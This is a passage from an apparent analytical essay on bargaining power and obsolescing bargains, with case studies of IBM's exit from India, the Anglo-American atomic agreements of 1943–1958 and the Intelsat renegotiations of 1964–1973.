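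Negandhi and Palia judge the policy a success because India obtained a real ownership share in foreign computer subsidiaries and Indian firms narrowed the technology gap. Output of computers, controls and instruments rose from 1.19 billion rupees in 1978 to 4.27 billion in 1984. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, cover more than computers, and can't show what would have happened if IBM had stayed. According to Business Today, IBM began exploring new business in India in 1980, with the Computer Maintenance Corporation as its first customer. After India relaxed its import rules in 1984, IBM won contracts that included the railways. Choudhury and Khanna's *Charting Dynamic Trajectories* treats IBM's exit and re-entry as a successful strategy. If they are right, IBM's fallback in 1977 was better than it looked, because by leaving it gave up only a few years in a small market.

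### Why technology helped one country and not the other

Mexico had eighteen applicants, so a lack of competing companies can't explain its weakness. A bigger difference between Mexico and India was how the technology was changing. Car making was becoming concentrated in fewer, larger firms, and the number of American car makers fell from nine to four in the two decades after the Second World War. American firms competed by changing their models every year, so a country that had learned to make last year's car still needed the next design. Computers changed faster than cars, but the changes made it cheaper to do without IBM.

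Mexico's fallback also depended on what Mexicans would buy. The state-owned vehicle company, Diesel Nacional, had already designed a successful truck, and Bennett and Sharpe believe Mexico could probably have produced a plain, working car. But the middle classes, whose support the government needed, wanted modern American-style cars. India had more control over its buyers. Its Department of Electronics had authority over computer imports, so an office that wanted a foreign machine needed approval from officials who were trying to build up Indian suppliers.

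India's government also coordinated its policy better than Mexico's did. In 1971 India put one scientist, M. G. K. Menon, in charge of both its Electronics Commission and its Department of Electronics, and the department's control over imports became formal in 1975. Mexico's car policy belonged to a ministry that the finance ministry was trying to weaken. Newspapers and members of parliament did attack India's electronics department in 1977 and 1978. In March 1978 Desai set out a policy that let wholly Indian private firms into the market for small computers, which gave India still more alternatives to the foreign companies.

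The two cases differ in so many other ways that no single cause can fully explain their outcomes. Grieco pointed out that India was not the hardest test of whether a poor country can bargain with a powerful company, since few developing countries were as advanced. He concluded that certain developing countries were gaining the ability to negotiate with high-technology companies faster than scholars of Vernon's school had thought.

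### Tests on hundreds of companies

Statistical studies can show whether either story is typical, but they need a single measure of bargaining success that works across many countries. Most have used the foreign parent's ownership share in the local subsidiary. The assumption is that companies generally want full ownership and governments want local partners, so a high share means that the company bargained well.

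Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, found that this share was related to the company's level of technology, the variety of its products, how far it set them apart from competitors' products, the subsidiary's exports to other parts of the company, and competition from other multinationals. These are roughly the things that make a company hard or easy to replace. The size of the investment seemed to have no significant effect on government policy, but many large projects were in countries with lenient ownership rules, which makes an effect of size hard to isolate.

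The largest test, *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* by the management scholar Stephen Kobrin (1987), had a final sample of 563 subsidiaries in 49 countries. Kobrin started with 203 large American firms that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad. He removed mining and oil companies, conglomerates that fitted no single industry, and firms in industries that mostly export, such as aircraft. That left 162 firms, of which 139 appeared to manufacture in developing countries. His sources included a postal survey.

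An ownership share can't go above 100%, and many subsidiaries reach that limit, so a company that barely persuaded the host to allow full ownership looks the same as one that could have demanded much more. Kobrin compared this to estimating demand for a stadium that often sells out, where ticket sales show only that demand at least matched the number of seats. He used a tobit model, a form of regression that allows for this limit.

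Kobrin found that relative bargaining power helped explain ownership, but that power in manufacturing did not inherently drift towards the host, as researchers had found it did in mining and oil. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into the company's global production. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, he concluded, the bargain would obsolesce very slowly, and the company might even gain power. This may be because companies did most of their research at home, so a host could learn to run the plant without getting any closer to designing the next product. By Kobrin's figures, American parent companies did about $37.6 billion of research and development at home in 1982, compared with $260 million done by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries.

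Kobrin notes that Vernon had allowed for some of this in *Sovereignty at Bay*, where he said companies could regain their early advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew. But India's experience doesn't fit Kobrin's rule well. Computing was among the most research-intensive industries in the world, and rapid change in the industry weakened IBM. The outcome seems to depend on whether new technology makes the company harder or easier to replace, and research spending doesn't measure that.

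Kobrin's evidence is also limited because he compared companies with one another rather than following them over time, so he had to infer how bargains change from differences between industries. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of his observations, though his main results held when he accounted for this.

Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, did follow companies over time. According to Eden and colleagues, he studied how the Indian government treated American, British and other European subsidiaries between 1973 and 1985. He distinguished success in a single negotiation (static) from the trend over several negotiations (dynamic). For example, one company might keep 74% of its subsidiary in its first talks with the government and 40% in its second, while another keeps 51% both times. The first company did better at the start, but only its bargain obsolesced.

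Vachani found evidence that bargains did obsolesce, which makes his study the most favourable to Vernon of the three. Companies with more advanced technology and larger investments held on to their positions better over the long run. The result for size fits poorly with the simple version of the model, in which a large investment should give the host more leverage over the company. Perhaps a large investor also matters more to the host's economy, as the car makers did in Mexico. The result for technology may be partly due to Indian law, which let companies with sophisticated technology keep 74%. But the law may still reflect bargaining power, since the government wrote it knowing which companies it most needed to keep.

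### What a share of ownership leaves out

The same share can be a victory or a defeat. Kobrin gives the example of a parent that ends up with 60%. If it wanted 100% and the host wanted it to have 50%, it did badly. If it wanted only 66% and the host wanted 40%, it got most of what it was after. The economist Donald Lecraw tried to correct for this in 1984 by dividing the company's gain over the host's goal by the distance still separating it from its own goal:

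(actual share − host's goal) / (company's goal − actual share)

The first parent scores 10/40, or 0.25, and the second scores 20/6, or about 3.3. Nobody can observe the goals, so Lecraw used the highest share that a company held in any country as its goal, and the lowest share that any foreign company held in a country as that government's goal. But a company may want a local partner in one country and not in another, so a low share in a developing country is sometimes what the company wanted. Kobrin cites survey work by Paul Beamish on why companies enter joint ventures. In developing countries, 57% of respondents named government pressure as a reason and 38% named the need for a partner's skills, while in developed countries the figures were 17% and 64%.

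Ownership also leaves out most of what governments bargain for. Ford kept 100% of its Mexican subsidiary, so by this measure Mexico got nothing from Ford, even though Ford had to buy or make 60% of each car in Mexico. Ownership doesn't show who runs the business either, since Kennecott went on managing El Teniente after selling 51% of it. Older subsidiaries can also distort the results. Most foreign food companies were in Mexico before a 1973 law generally capped new foreign stakes at 49%, so a high share may only show that a company arrived early.

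Companies that leave are an even bigger problem, because a sample of existing subsidiaries doesn't include them. IBM would count as having kept full ownership in India in 1977, then be missing from the data a year later. If the companies that most dislike sharing ownership are also the most likely to leave, the data will make host governments look weaker than they are.

### The political bargaining model

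Eden and colleagues responded to these mixed findings with the political bargaining model, a version of Vernon's theory that does not assume bargaining power shifts to the host country over time. In their model, companies and governments keep bargaining, even after the initial investment, over taxes, trade rules and other policies that affect a whole industry, often with several companies on different sides.

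The wider model also gives more weight to the past. A company or government that has signed one agreement may be unable to offer different terms in the next, and international trade rules limit what a host can do to a company already there. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, applied these ideas to the Canadian car industry. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had dominated the industry since the 1920s, and a 1965 agreement with the United States, the Auto Pact, formalised their position as insiders. Honda, Toyota and Hyundai opened plants in the mid-1980s and wanted favourable treatment too. Eden and Molot tested five propositions against nine policy decisions and concluded that being foreign, rivalry between firms and the government's earlier commitments largely determined who won. The test was small, but it could have shown the propositions to be wrong.

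It is harder to say what the general version of the model rules out. It holds that the outcome should favour the party with the most actual bargaining power, meaning its potential power after allowing for constraints. If an analyst can find those constraints only by looking at who won, the model will fit every case without predicting any. Bennett and Sharpe had warned in 1979 against judging power from the outcome alone. The model also defines the winner loosely, as the party that comes closest to achieving its goals. IBM wanted to keep full ownership of its subsidiaries everywhere, and it did so by leaving India. India wanted its own computer industry, and it got one for a time. By this definition both won, although the negotiation ended without a deal.

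An analyst who estimates each side's fallbacks before the talks begin can use the model to make some predictions. In 1968, an observer who counted the computer suppliers in India would have expected the government to back down. An observer who did the same in 1977 would have seen that the government no longer had to, but predicting that IBM would leave would also have required knowing how much IBM feared setting a precedent. Over the longer run, the model predicts that terms will move towards the host as the company becomes easier to replace, and towards the company as the host's economy comes to depend on it. If a host gained new suppliers and capable local firms but still had to accept steadily worse terms, that would be evidence against the model, unless something else had made the host more dependent.

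Vernon made such a prediction himself in his 1998 book *In the Eye of the Hurricane*. He called the friendly relations between governments and multinationals at the end of the 1990s unusual and expected more conflict early in the next century. A few years later, Eden and colleagues thought Russia and Venezuela were already proving him right. Both countries depend largely on oil and gas, where a company's wells and pipelines are as hard to move as a copper mine.

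## Britain's atomic bargain with the United States, 1943–1958

The cases so far involved companies bargaining with governments, whereas in the 1940s two allied governments bargained over the atomic bomb. Britain, the weaker ally, had begun with the better research. It shared that research with the United States and helped build the first bombs there, but by the start of 1947 it had lost access to the results. It regained access in 1958, after building its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

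Britain played three of the roles an ally can play. It was an investor when it sent its scientists and their knowledge to American laboratories, a supplier when it held uranium the Americans needed, and a would-be customer for American designs.

### An early lead and a slow reply

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. A British committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in two years, though Britain might not be able to afford it. The Americans were behind, and when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over that August to ask why they had ignored the British findings, he found that the head of their uranium committee had locked the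 reports in a safe.

Britain's bargaining power was probably greatest in the next few months. In October 1941 President Roosevelt heard the British conclusions from Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill, suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, when he said he was willing to collaborate. The programmes stayed separate, partly because British officials doubted American security and feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war, leaving Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

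The United States then entered the war and began to spend heavily. British scientists who visited in 1942 were astounded by the progress. That July Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should seek a merger while it still had something to contribute. Britain's research was losing value as the Americans caught up, and Britain had let most of a year go by without a deal.

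Bush and his colleague James Conant had already decided they no longer needed British help, and in October 1942 they convinced Roosevelt. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and should share as little as it could. The Americans stopped passing on information about plutonium and bomb design. Britain retaliated by withholding its scientists, which slowed some of the American work, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether.

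British officials next estimated what their fallback, building a bomb alone, would take. A plant to separate uranium-235 might cost £53 million, including research. A reactor to make plutonium would have to be built in Canada, would cost £5 million, and might take five years. Heavy water and uranium metal would cost up to £11.5 million more. The whole effort would cost nearly £70 million and need about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel in wartime, and it would probably finish too late to affect the fighting in Europe. The officials agreed unanimously to approach the Americans again before trying to build a bomb alone.

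### The promises made at Quebec

The Americans still wanted a little British help. By March 1943 Bush and Conant thought that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and one or two others could contribute enough to justify telling them how the bomb worked. Churchill also pressed Roosevelt in person, and Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told him he had to honour the firm commitment he had made. Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

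In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, Churchill disclaimed any post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists in the two countries would exchange information fully if they were working on the same part of the project. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case, where they helped to finish the bomb sooner.

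The terms on information reflected the two countries' bargaining power in 1943. Anderson, who negotiated for Britain, won the joint committee, but nothing in the final text contradicted existing American policy on sharing information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, used the loose wording to keep the work in separate compartments. A British–Canadian laboratory in Montreal received data from American research reactors but nothing from the reactors that produced plutonium or about the metal's chemistry.

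The consent clause was much more generous to Britain than its bargaining position would suggest. It troubled Stimson, and Congress would hardly have accepted it. One explanation is that the clause did not constrain Roosevelt in 1943, when neither country had a bomb, whereas he had to share information immediately. Churchill's concession was also distant. American officials suspected that Britain wanted their knowledge for its chemical industry, so he gave up commercial rights to protect his higher priority, a British bomb after the war. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of Britain's atomic programme, judged that the idea of an independent deterrent was by then well entrenched.

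After the Quebec Agreement, Britain committed itself to the American project. Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America, gave up hope of a separate British project during the war and tried to meet every request from Groves. Britain also broke a promise to share nuclear information with France after the Americans objected. The scientists later came home with much of what they had learned, but Britain could not recover the years it might have spent on its own project, which were its main sunk commitment.

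*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) extended the bargain into peacetime. The two leaders signed this short aide-mémoire at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, agreeing that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments chose to end it. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the atomic project. Neither the aide-mémoire nor the original agreement set a date for reviewing the terms, as the Intelsat satellite agreements later did. In July 1945 Britain gave its formal consent to the use of the bomb against Japan.

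### New leaders and the McMahon Act

Roosevelt died in April 1945, having told almost none of his advisers about the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. When the British mentioned it that June, the Americans could not find their copy. Churchill supplied a photograph, but Groves still questioned whether the document was genuine. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, where someone had apparently filed it thinking that tube alloys had to do with naval guns or boilers.

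In November 1945 the new president, Harry Truman, and the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a statement with Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. A memorandum by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes their later quarrel over its meaning. Britain wanted help with reactors for making plutonium, but Truman answered that the statement covered only basic scientific information and that nobody had told him it meant more. Attlee said that Britain had voluntarily given up its own atomic projects during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He added that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less readily when Britain stood to gain.

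Attlee was complaining that Britain had lost leverage through its commitments. It had already contributed its knowledge and delayed its own programme, and the United States now had a working bomb. Truman's reading had some support, because a longer memorandum that Anderson and Groves signed the same week confined full cooperation to basic research. The American members of the joint committee also argued that the UN Charter would oblige them to register any new agreement with the United Nations, and they were uneasy about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

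Congress then made the refusal law with the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and barred allies from receiving "restricted data". Congress passed it without knowing about the wartime promises. When it took effect, the British scientists still in America could no longer see papers they had written days before. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) records that in February Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, told the British and Canadians that the ban on sharing industrial information would last until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed against destructive use. He also promised to warn them, as far as possible, if congressional committees had to learn about the wartime arrangements.

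Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy finally heard an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. Its members were furious that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb. A Soviet agent had reported the terms to Moscow more than three and a half years earlier, about two weeks after the signing.

A promise by one government may not bind the next, and this one was especially weak because so few people knew of it. In the House of Commons in April 1954, Churchill accepted that neither country had ratified the Quebec Agreement and that the War Cabinet had known only that some agreement existed (Hansard, 1954). According to *The Nuclear Certificate*, he had refused even to consult the ministers in charge of the armed forces. But Roosevelt could hardly have offered the veto openly, since a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Because the promise was secret,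 Congress could legislate against it without realising.

### What uranium could still buy

Britain still had a claim on uranium ore. In June 1944 the wartime partners had set up a joint purchasing body, whose most important source was the Belgian Congo. The United States took all the Congo's wartime output because Britain did not yet need any. In July 1946, with a British programme under way, the two governments agreed to split new ore equally for the time being. Britain's share grew to about 3,200 tons, far more than it immediately needed, while the American programme ran short.

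Officials in Washington discussed the problem in November 1947, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) show why they could not simply buy the ore. Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, thought no British government would give up such an important asset for a sum that would barely ease its financial crisis. Many in Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of Marshall Plan aid, but Lovett opposed this, partly because he expected it to harm relations with Europe and partly because he doubted it would produce the ore.

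Edmund Gullion, a State Department official, pointed out that the department was now proposing to share the same information the government had been prepared to offer in November 1945, when it was under less pressure. Britain's hold on continuing uranium supply had led the Americans to renew an offer they had withdrawn. The Atomic Energy Commission was more cautious and warned that the McMahon Act might not allow the information to be shared.

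The talks opened in December. According to State Department minutes, Lovett told the British he had brought them forward to keep atomic matters out of the congressional debate on European aid. He may have meant this only as an explanation, but the British could see that atomic matters might enter that debate if the talks failed. Lovett also said that most of the Americans present were new to the subject and that it was best to "start afresh" without arguing over old texts, which suited the Americans because they had made the more generous promises.

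Britain, the United States and Canada agreed a *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, on 7 January 1948. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right of consent and the president lost his say over British industrial uses. The United States got all the Congo's ore output for two years, 250 tons already on the way to Britain, and most of the British stockpile. Britain kept its seat on the joint committee and enough ore for its current projects. It also got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed.

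Two weeks later Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that the British had arrived under orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile, and had changed their position after going home midway to consult. He called the exchange of information "heavily loaded in our favor". Lovett was trying to win over sceptical legislators, but Arneson's later memorandum supports his account on the main points. The United States kept getting most of the ore and shared less information than Britain wanted.

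Uranium gave Britain some leverage, since the Americans would have had little reason to reopen the talks without it. But Britain gave up most of its stockpile for an exchange of information whose extent the Americans would decide later. It might have done better to release the ore in stages as the information arrived. The joint purchasing effort also found new sources of uranium, which helped both countries but made Britain's claim on Congolese ore less valuable.

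The right of consent may not have been worth much by 1948, because Britain could not enforce it. Its loss became a political issue in 1954, after American hydrogen bomb tests alarmed the public and Churchill blamed the Labour government. According to Hansard, Labour's Tony Benn replied in the Commons that both Truman and the White House had said the Quebec Agreement never covered the hydrogen bomb. Even if Britain had kept the right, the two governments might have disagreed about whether it applied to that weapon.

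### British bombs and the agreement of 1958

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. They feared that the United States would return to isolation and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power, and they resented the end of American cooperation. The scientists who had worked in America knew a great deal about what to do, but less about plutonium metallurgy, which Britain had to learn for itself.

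Britain tested its first bomb in Australia on 3 October 1952. Hopes that this would persuade the Americans to resume full cooperation faded quickly because the United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month later. In April 1954 Churchill told Parliament that secrecy under the McMahon Act had "proved decisive", though he also claimed that Britain's own work had given it an independent position. A week later he confirmed that the two countries had no agreement to exchange information on weapon design or production. Britain produced atomic bombs slowly and had only ten in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. By then the cabinet had approved a hydrogen bomb, and Britain successfully tested its own design in November 1957.

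In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act so that the United States could share weapon design information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified. That July the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which covers the exchange of secret information about nuclear weapons and provided for the sale of an American submarine reactor. It is still in force.

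By 1958 Britain's fallback was much better than in 1943. If talks had failed, it would still have had nuclear weapons, though fewer and at greater cost, and the Americans would have protected little by refusing to share. Britain could also offer its own research. Its access to American weapon design now rested on a public law, something neither Roosevelt nor Truman had been able to give it.

| Years | What changed for Britain | Type of change |
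|---|---|---|
| 1941–42 | American research overtook its own | Decline by growth |
| 1943 | Its scientists' skills helped it rejoin the project | Continuing supply |
| 1945–46 | It lost access to American results after delaying its own programme | Decline by commitment |
| 1947–48 | Its claim on Congo uranium bought a limited exchange | Continuing supply |
| 1948 | It gave up its right of consent, which it could not enforce | Mainly decline by commitment |
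| After 1948 | It had shipped most of its ore, and new sources opened | Decline by commitment and by growth |
| 1952–58 | It built its own bombs and won a new agreement | Improved fallback |

### Law, secrecy and spies

Most of this story can be told without a theory of bargaining. On this reading, Britain lost out because Roosevelt kept his promises to Britain secret, and after he died Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing about them. Arneson blamed the Act for the narrow exchange of atomic information after 1948. Churchill thought many American officials and scientists wanted to share more but that only Congress could let them. The Act also shut out every other ally, whatever its bargaining power.

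Spy cases further damaged atomic cooperation. In 1945 the Soviet official Igor Gouzenko defected, and his information led to the conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory. The case made it politically impossible for American officials to share information with Britain. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, was also exposed as a Soviet spy. Even before that, in a September 1949 poll, 72% of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England.

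The order of events suggests that the rival explanation is incomplete. The Americans cut Britain off in 1942, before any such law existed or any of these spies had been exposed. Truman refused to help with reactors in April 1946, more than three months before he signed the McMahon Act. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, although Fuchs had done far more damage than Nunn May.

Britain had its own bomb in 1952 but did not get a full exchange with the United States for almost six years, whereas a bargaining model based only on fallbacks would predict an earlier improvement. Domestic law explains much of the delay, since even a willing president needed Congress to change it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also gave Americans a new reason to pool research with allies. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb only a month later, so this case cannot show how much each event contributed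 to the exchange.

The McMahon Act also strengthened the American position in 1947, because American negotiators could truthfully say they were unable to offer more. Britain had no comparable law to protect its uranium, and its negotiators had only instructions that the cabinet could change during the talks.

### What Britain was able to rebuild

Britain recovered because it could rebuild the technology. Its scientists had worked inside the American project and knew which methods succeeded, and it had ore for its reactors. An atomic bomb also stays useful when another country has better ones, so a dozen or so gave Britain some independence. The same strategy would be much harder for an ally that had only bought the finished product. A customer who uses a frontier model through an online service, for example, learns very little about how to train one.

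The pace of technical change also matters. Britain's first atomic test in 1952 brought little reward because the Americans had moved on to the hydrogen bomb, and Britain took five more years to catch up. If the United States had produced a new kind of weapon every year, Britain might never have reached the point at which the Americans gave up so little by sharing. Even catching up might not have been enough, since France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement.

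## Intelsat, 1964–1973: satellite terms with a fixed date for renegotiation

The European states that wanted a part in satellite communications in the 1960s could renegotiate with the United States more easily than Britain could over atomic weapons, because their first agreement with the Americans promised new talks and set a date for them. Britain had to build its own bombs before the United States would reopen the atomic bargain.

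The United States' allies had very little to bargain with at first. The United States had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and it had the only rockets its allies could use. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. It raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history written to draw lessons for AI, recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they couldn't, and decided to get the best terms available. They wanted access to the technology, a say in running the system and orders for their own industries.

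The Americans had their own reasons to hurry. They were losing the space race and wanted a quick success. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a system that served only rich countries, and that new transatlantic cables, expected by 1966, would take the traffic from satellites. An international satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so foreign governments had to build stations or let Americans build them.

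### The interim terms of 1964

The agreement that set up Intelsat, the organisation that would own the satellites, opened for signature in August 1964. Members shared an estimated cost of $200 million according to quotas, which also determined their ownership and votes. The quotas in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) give Comsat 61% and the European members 30.5%, including 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan had the other 8.5%. Europe's share of the cost was about $61 million. The quotas were based on estimates of telephone traffic, and the Americans raised theirs by counting long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii.

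Comsat needed at least 12.5 votes beyond its own for fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had insisted on including in the talks as a counterweight to Europe, together held only 8.5, so at least one European member had to agree. But for some of the decisions needed for global coverage, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not stop them, and no decision could pass over Comsat's opposition. The rules limited newcomers to 17% in total, so Comsat's 61% share could not fall below about 50.6% (61 × 0.83).

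Comsat was also the manager. It recommended the satellites, ran them and chose the contractors, although contracts above $500,000 needed the members' approval. It had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and had to spread orders in proportion to quotas only when bids were comparable. This rule favoured American firms. Pelton (2025) lists a dozen, including Boeing and Hughes, that were ready to support the new industry. Such firms already had the testing laboratories and clean rooms the work required.

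The renegotiation clause required the members to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members would aim to have a permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The new terms had to protect the money members had already invested, which guarded against the loss of bargaining power that can follow once money is committed. A member could also leave on three months' notice if it paid its share of the bills.

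The 1964 agreement guaranteed Europe a renegotiation but not a better result. Its terms stayed in force until a permanent agreement replaced them, so Comsat would keep its majority for as long as the talks failed to produce one.

### Why a review date suited both sides

According to Forethought, the promise to negotiate permanent terms later was largely a concession to Europe. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible while they still had that lead. In the model's terms, the leader faced decline by growth, and the allies' fallback would probably improve.

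Suppose a satellite system is worth 100 a year for twenty years. The ally has no alternative at first, and a permanent deal would give it 30 a year, but both sides expect that in five years it could get 45. The permanent deal would give the ally 600 in total and the leader 1,400. If the ally instead accepts 15 a year for the first five years in return for new talks, and then gets 45 a year, it receives 750 in total and the leader receives 1,250.

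Over the whole period, the leader gets 150 less from the interim deal than from the permanent one, so it will refuse the interim deal unless it cares more about the early years. If it counts each year after the fifth at a quarter of its value, the interim deal is worth about 631 to it and the permanent one about 613. Both sides then prefer the interim deal.

The United States cared more about the early years because the members would soon have to choose a type of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with cheaper ground stations, so poorer countries could afford to join. AT&T was developing satellites in lower orbits that needed much more expensive stations. Once Intelsat had built the system Washington wanted, control over later decisions mattered less to the United States.

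Intelsat is an exception to the lesson people tend to take from Vernon, that a party should get all it can before it commits. In 1964 Europe was committing a modest sum, and its bargaining power was about as low as it would ever be. If it had insisted on permanent terms then, it would have been bound by a treaty that reflected its weakness.

### What changed in the permanent agreement

The conference opened on time in February 1969, but the delegates did not agree on a text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise in 1970. The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late, and Comsat kept its interim powers in the meantime.

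The text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), ties each member's share to its use of the satellites. A Board of Governors makes the main decisions by weighted voting, and no governor may cast more than 40% of the votes. A proposal passes if at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes support it, or if all but three governors do, whatever their share of the votes. An American governor with 40% could stop the other members from reaching two-thirds, but on a board of about twenty they could still pass a proposal unless at least three of them joined the American in opposing it. A new assembly of governments, with one vote each, dealt mainly with general policy.

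| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's votes | 61%, and never below about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Extra votes Comsat needed for a major decision | 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some deadlocks | About 27 points, if it had 40% |
| Could Comsat block a major decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
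| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a review by the members |

The cap reduced Comsat's voting power. The United States still supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital in 1972, so its voting power fell by about twelve points more than its stake. Because shares were linked to use, a country whose traffic grew faster than America's would also gain voting power without another round of talks.

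Contracts changed much less. Comsat preferred to do research in its own laboratories, and outside contracts rose from 13% of research spending in 1968 to 50% by 1972 only because other members pressed for them. Intelsat still spent 92% of its money in the United States, and eight years of part-ownership had brought European firms few orders. These figures predate the permanent agreement, so they don't show how its terms later affected European industry.

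### How strong was Europe by 1971?

Neither growing technical skill nor voting power easily explains Europe's better terms. European governments hoped that competence in satellites would help them in the talks, but no European communications satellite had flown by 1971, and the European rocket programme was failing. Europe's voting share had not grown, because new members reduced everyone's quota. If Europe's quota fell in proportion to Comsat's, it was down to about 26% by 1972.

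American officials were reacting to what Europe might do next. In May 1966 Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international affairs, warned that Europe's space organisations could together build a satellite system that would seriously disrupt Intelsat. NASA's administrator, James Webb, expected that a launch site in French Guiana would enable them to do so. Some officials argued that Intelsat would stay healthy only if its main members felt like partners. The United States also wanted Europe to help pay for its space programme after the Moon landings, and offered it a part in the Space Shuttle during the Intelsat talks.

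A permanent agreement required the approval of two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the quotas, so the United States could block one but needed other members to pass it. Washington could have kept the interim terms indefinitely, but it seems to have judged that a smaller share of a system everyone used was better than a majority share of one its main partners might leave.

By then Intelsat had 77 members, many of them developing countries with no plans for rockets. These countries may have mattered as much as Europe did in the renegotiation. The United States had kept them out of the talks in 1963 and 1964 partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. The assembly agreed on in 1971 gave each country one vote.

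### Symphonie and the conditions on a launch

The United States still controlled the rockets, which let it take back some of what it had conceded. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy against helping other countries build communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat, which he relaxed somewhat in July 1967. In June 1967 France and West Germany had agreed to build an experimental satellite called Symphonie. The project let France share the costs and, according to AAAR (2014), could limit the growth of technical cooperation between Bonn and Washington. Its supporters also hoped it would help Europe in the Intelsat talks and show whether the Americans would launch a European commercial satellite.

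In October 1968 NASA answered that it would launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides understood that the satellite was experimental. Any later commercial service would have to follow Intelsat's rules. Symphonie's directors took this conditional offer as a refusal and chose a European rocket, Europa II. Europa II failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American conditions, and an American rocket launched the first Symphonie that year, four years later than planned.

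Meanwhile Washington changed its conditions for launching commercial satellites. In October 1970 it offered to launch a European regional satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it, which the Europeans took to mean a two-thirds vote against. In February 1971 it said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. With 77 members voting, Europe would have needed 26 on its side under the first rule and 52 under the second. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the change. The permanent agreement makes Intelsat's findings on separate systems recommendations only, but they were as good as binding for a country that needed an American rocket, and Intelsat's new voting rules could not remove that dependence.

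### The price of a European rocket

Ministers from ten European countries approved a new rocket, later named Ariane, on 31 July 1973. The American condition on Symphonie is the usual explanation. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* calls it the impetus for the programme, though ArianeGroup builds the rocket and has a reason to prefer this account. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, thought that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, who also headed the agency, said only that Symphonie contributed to the decision.

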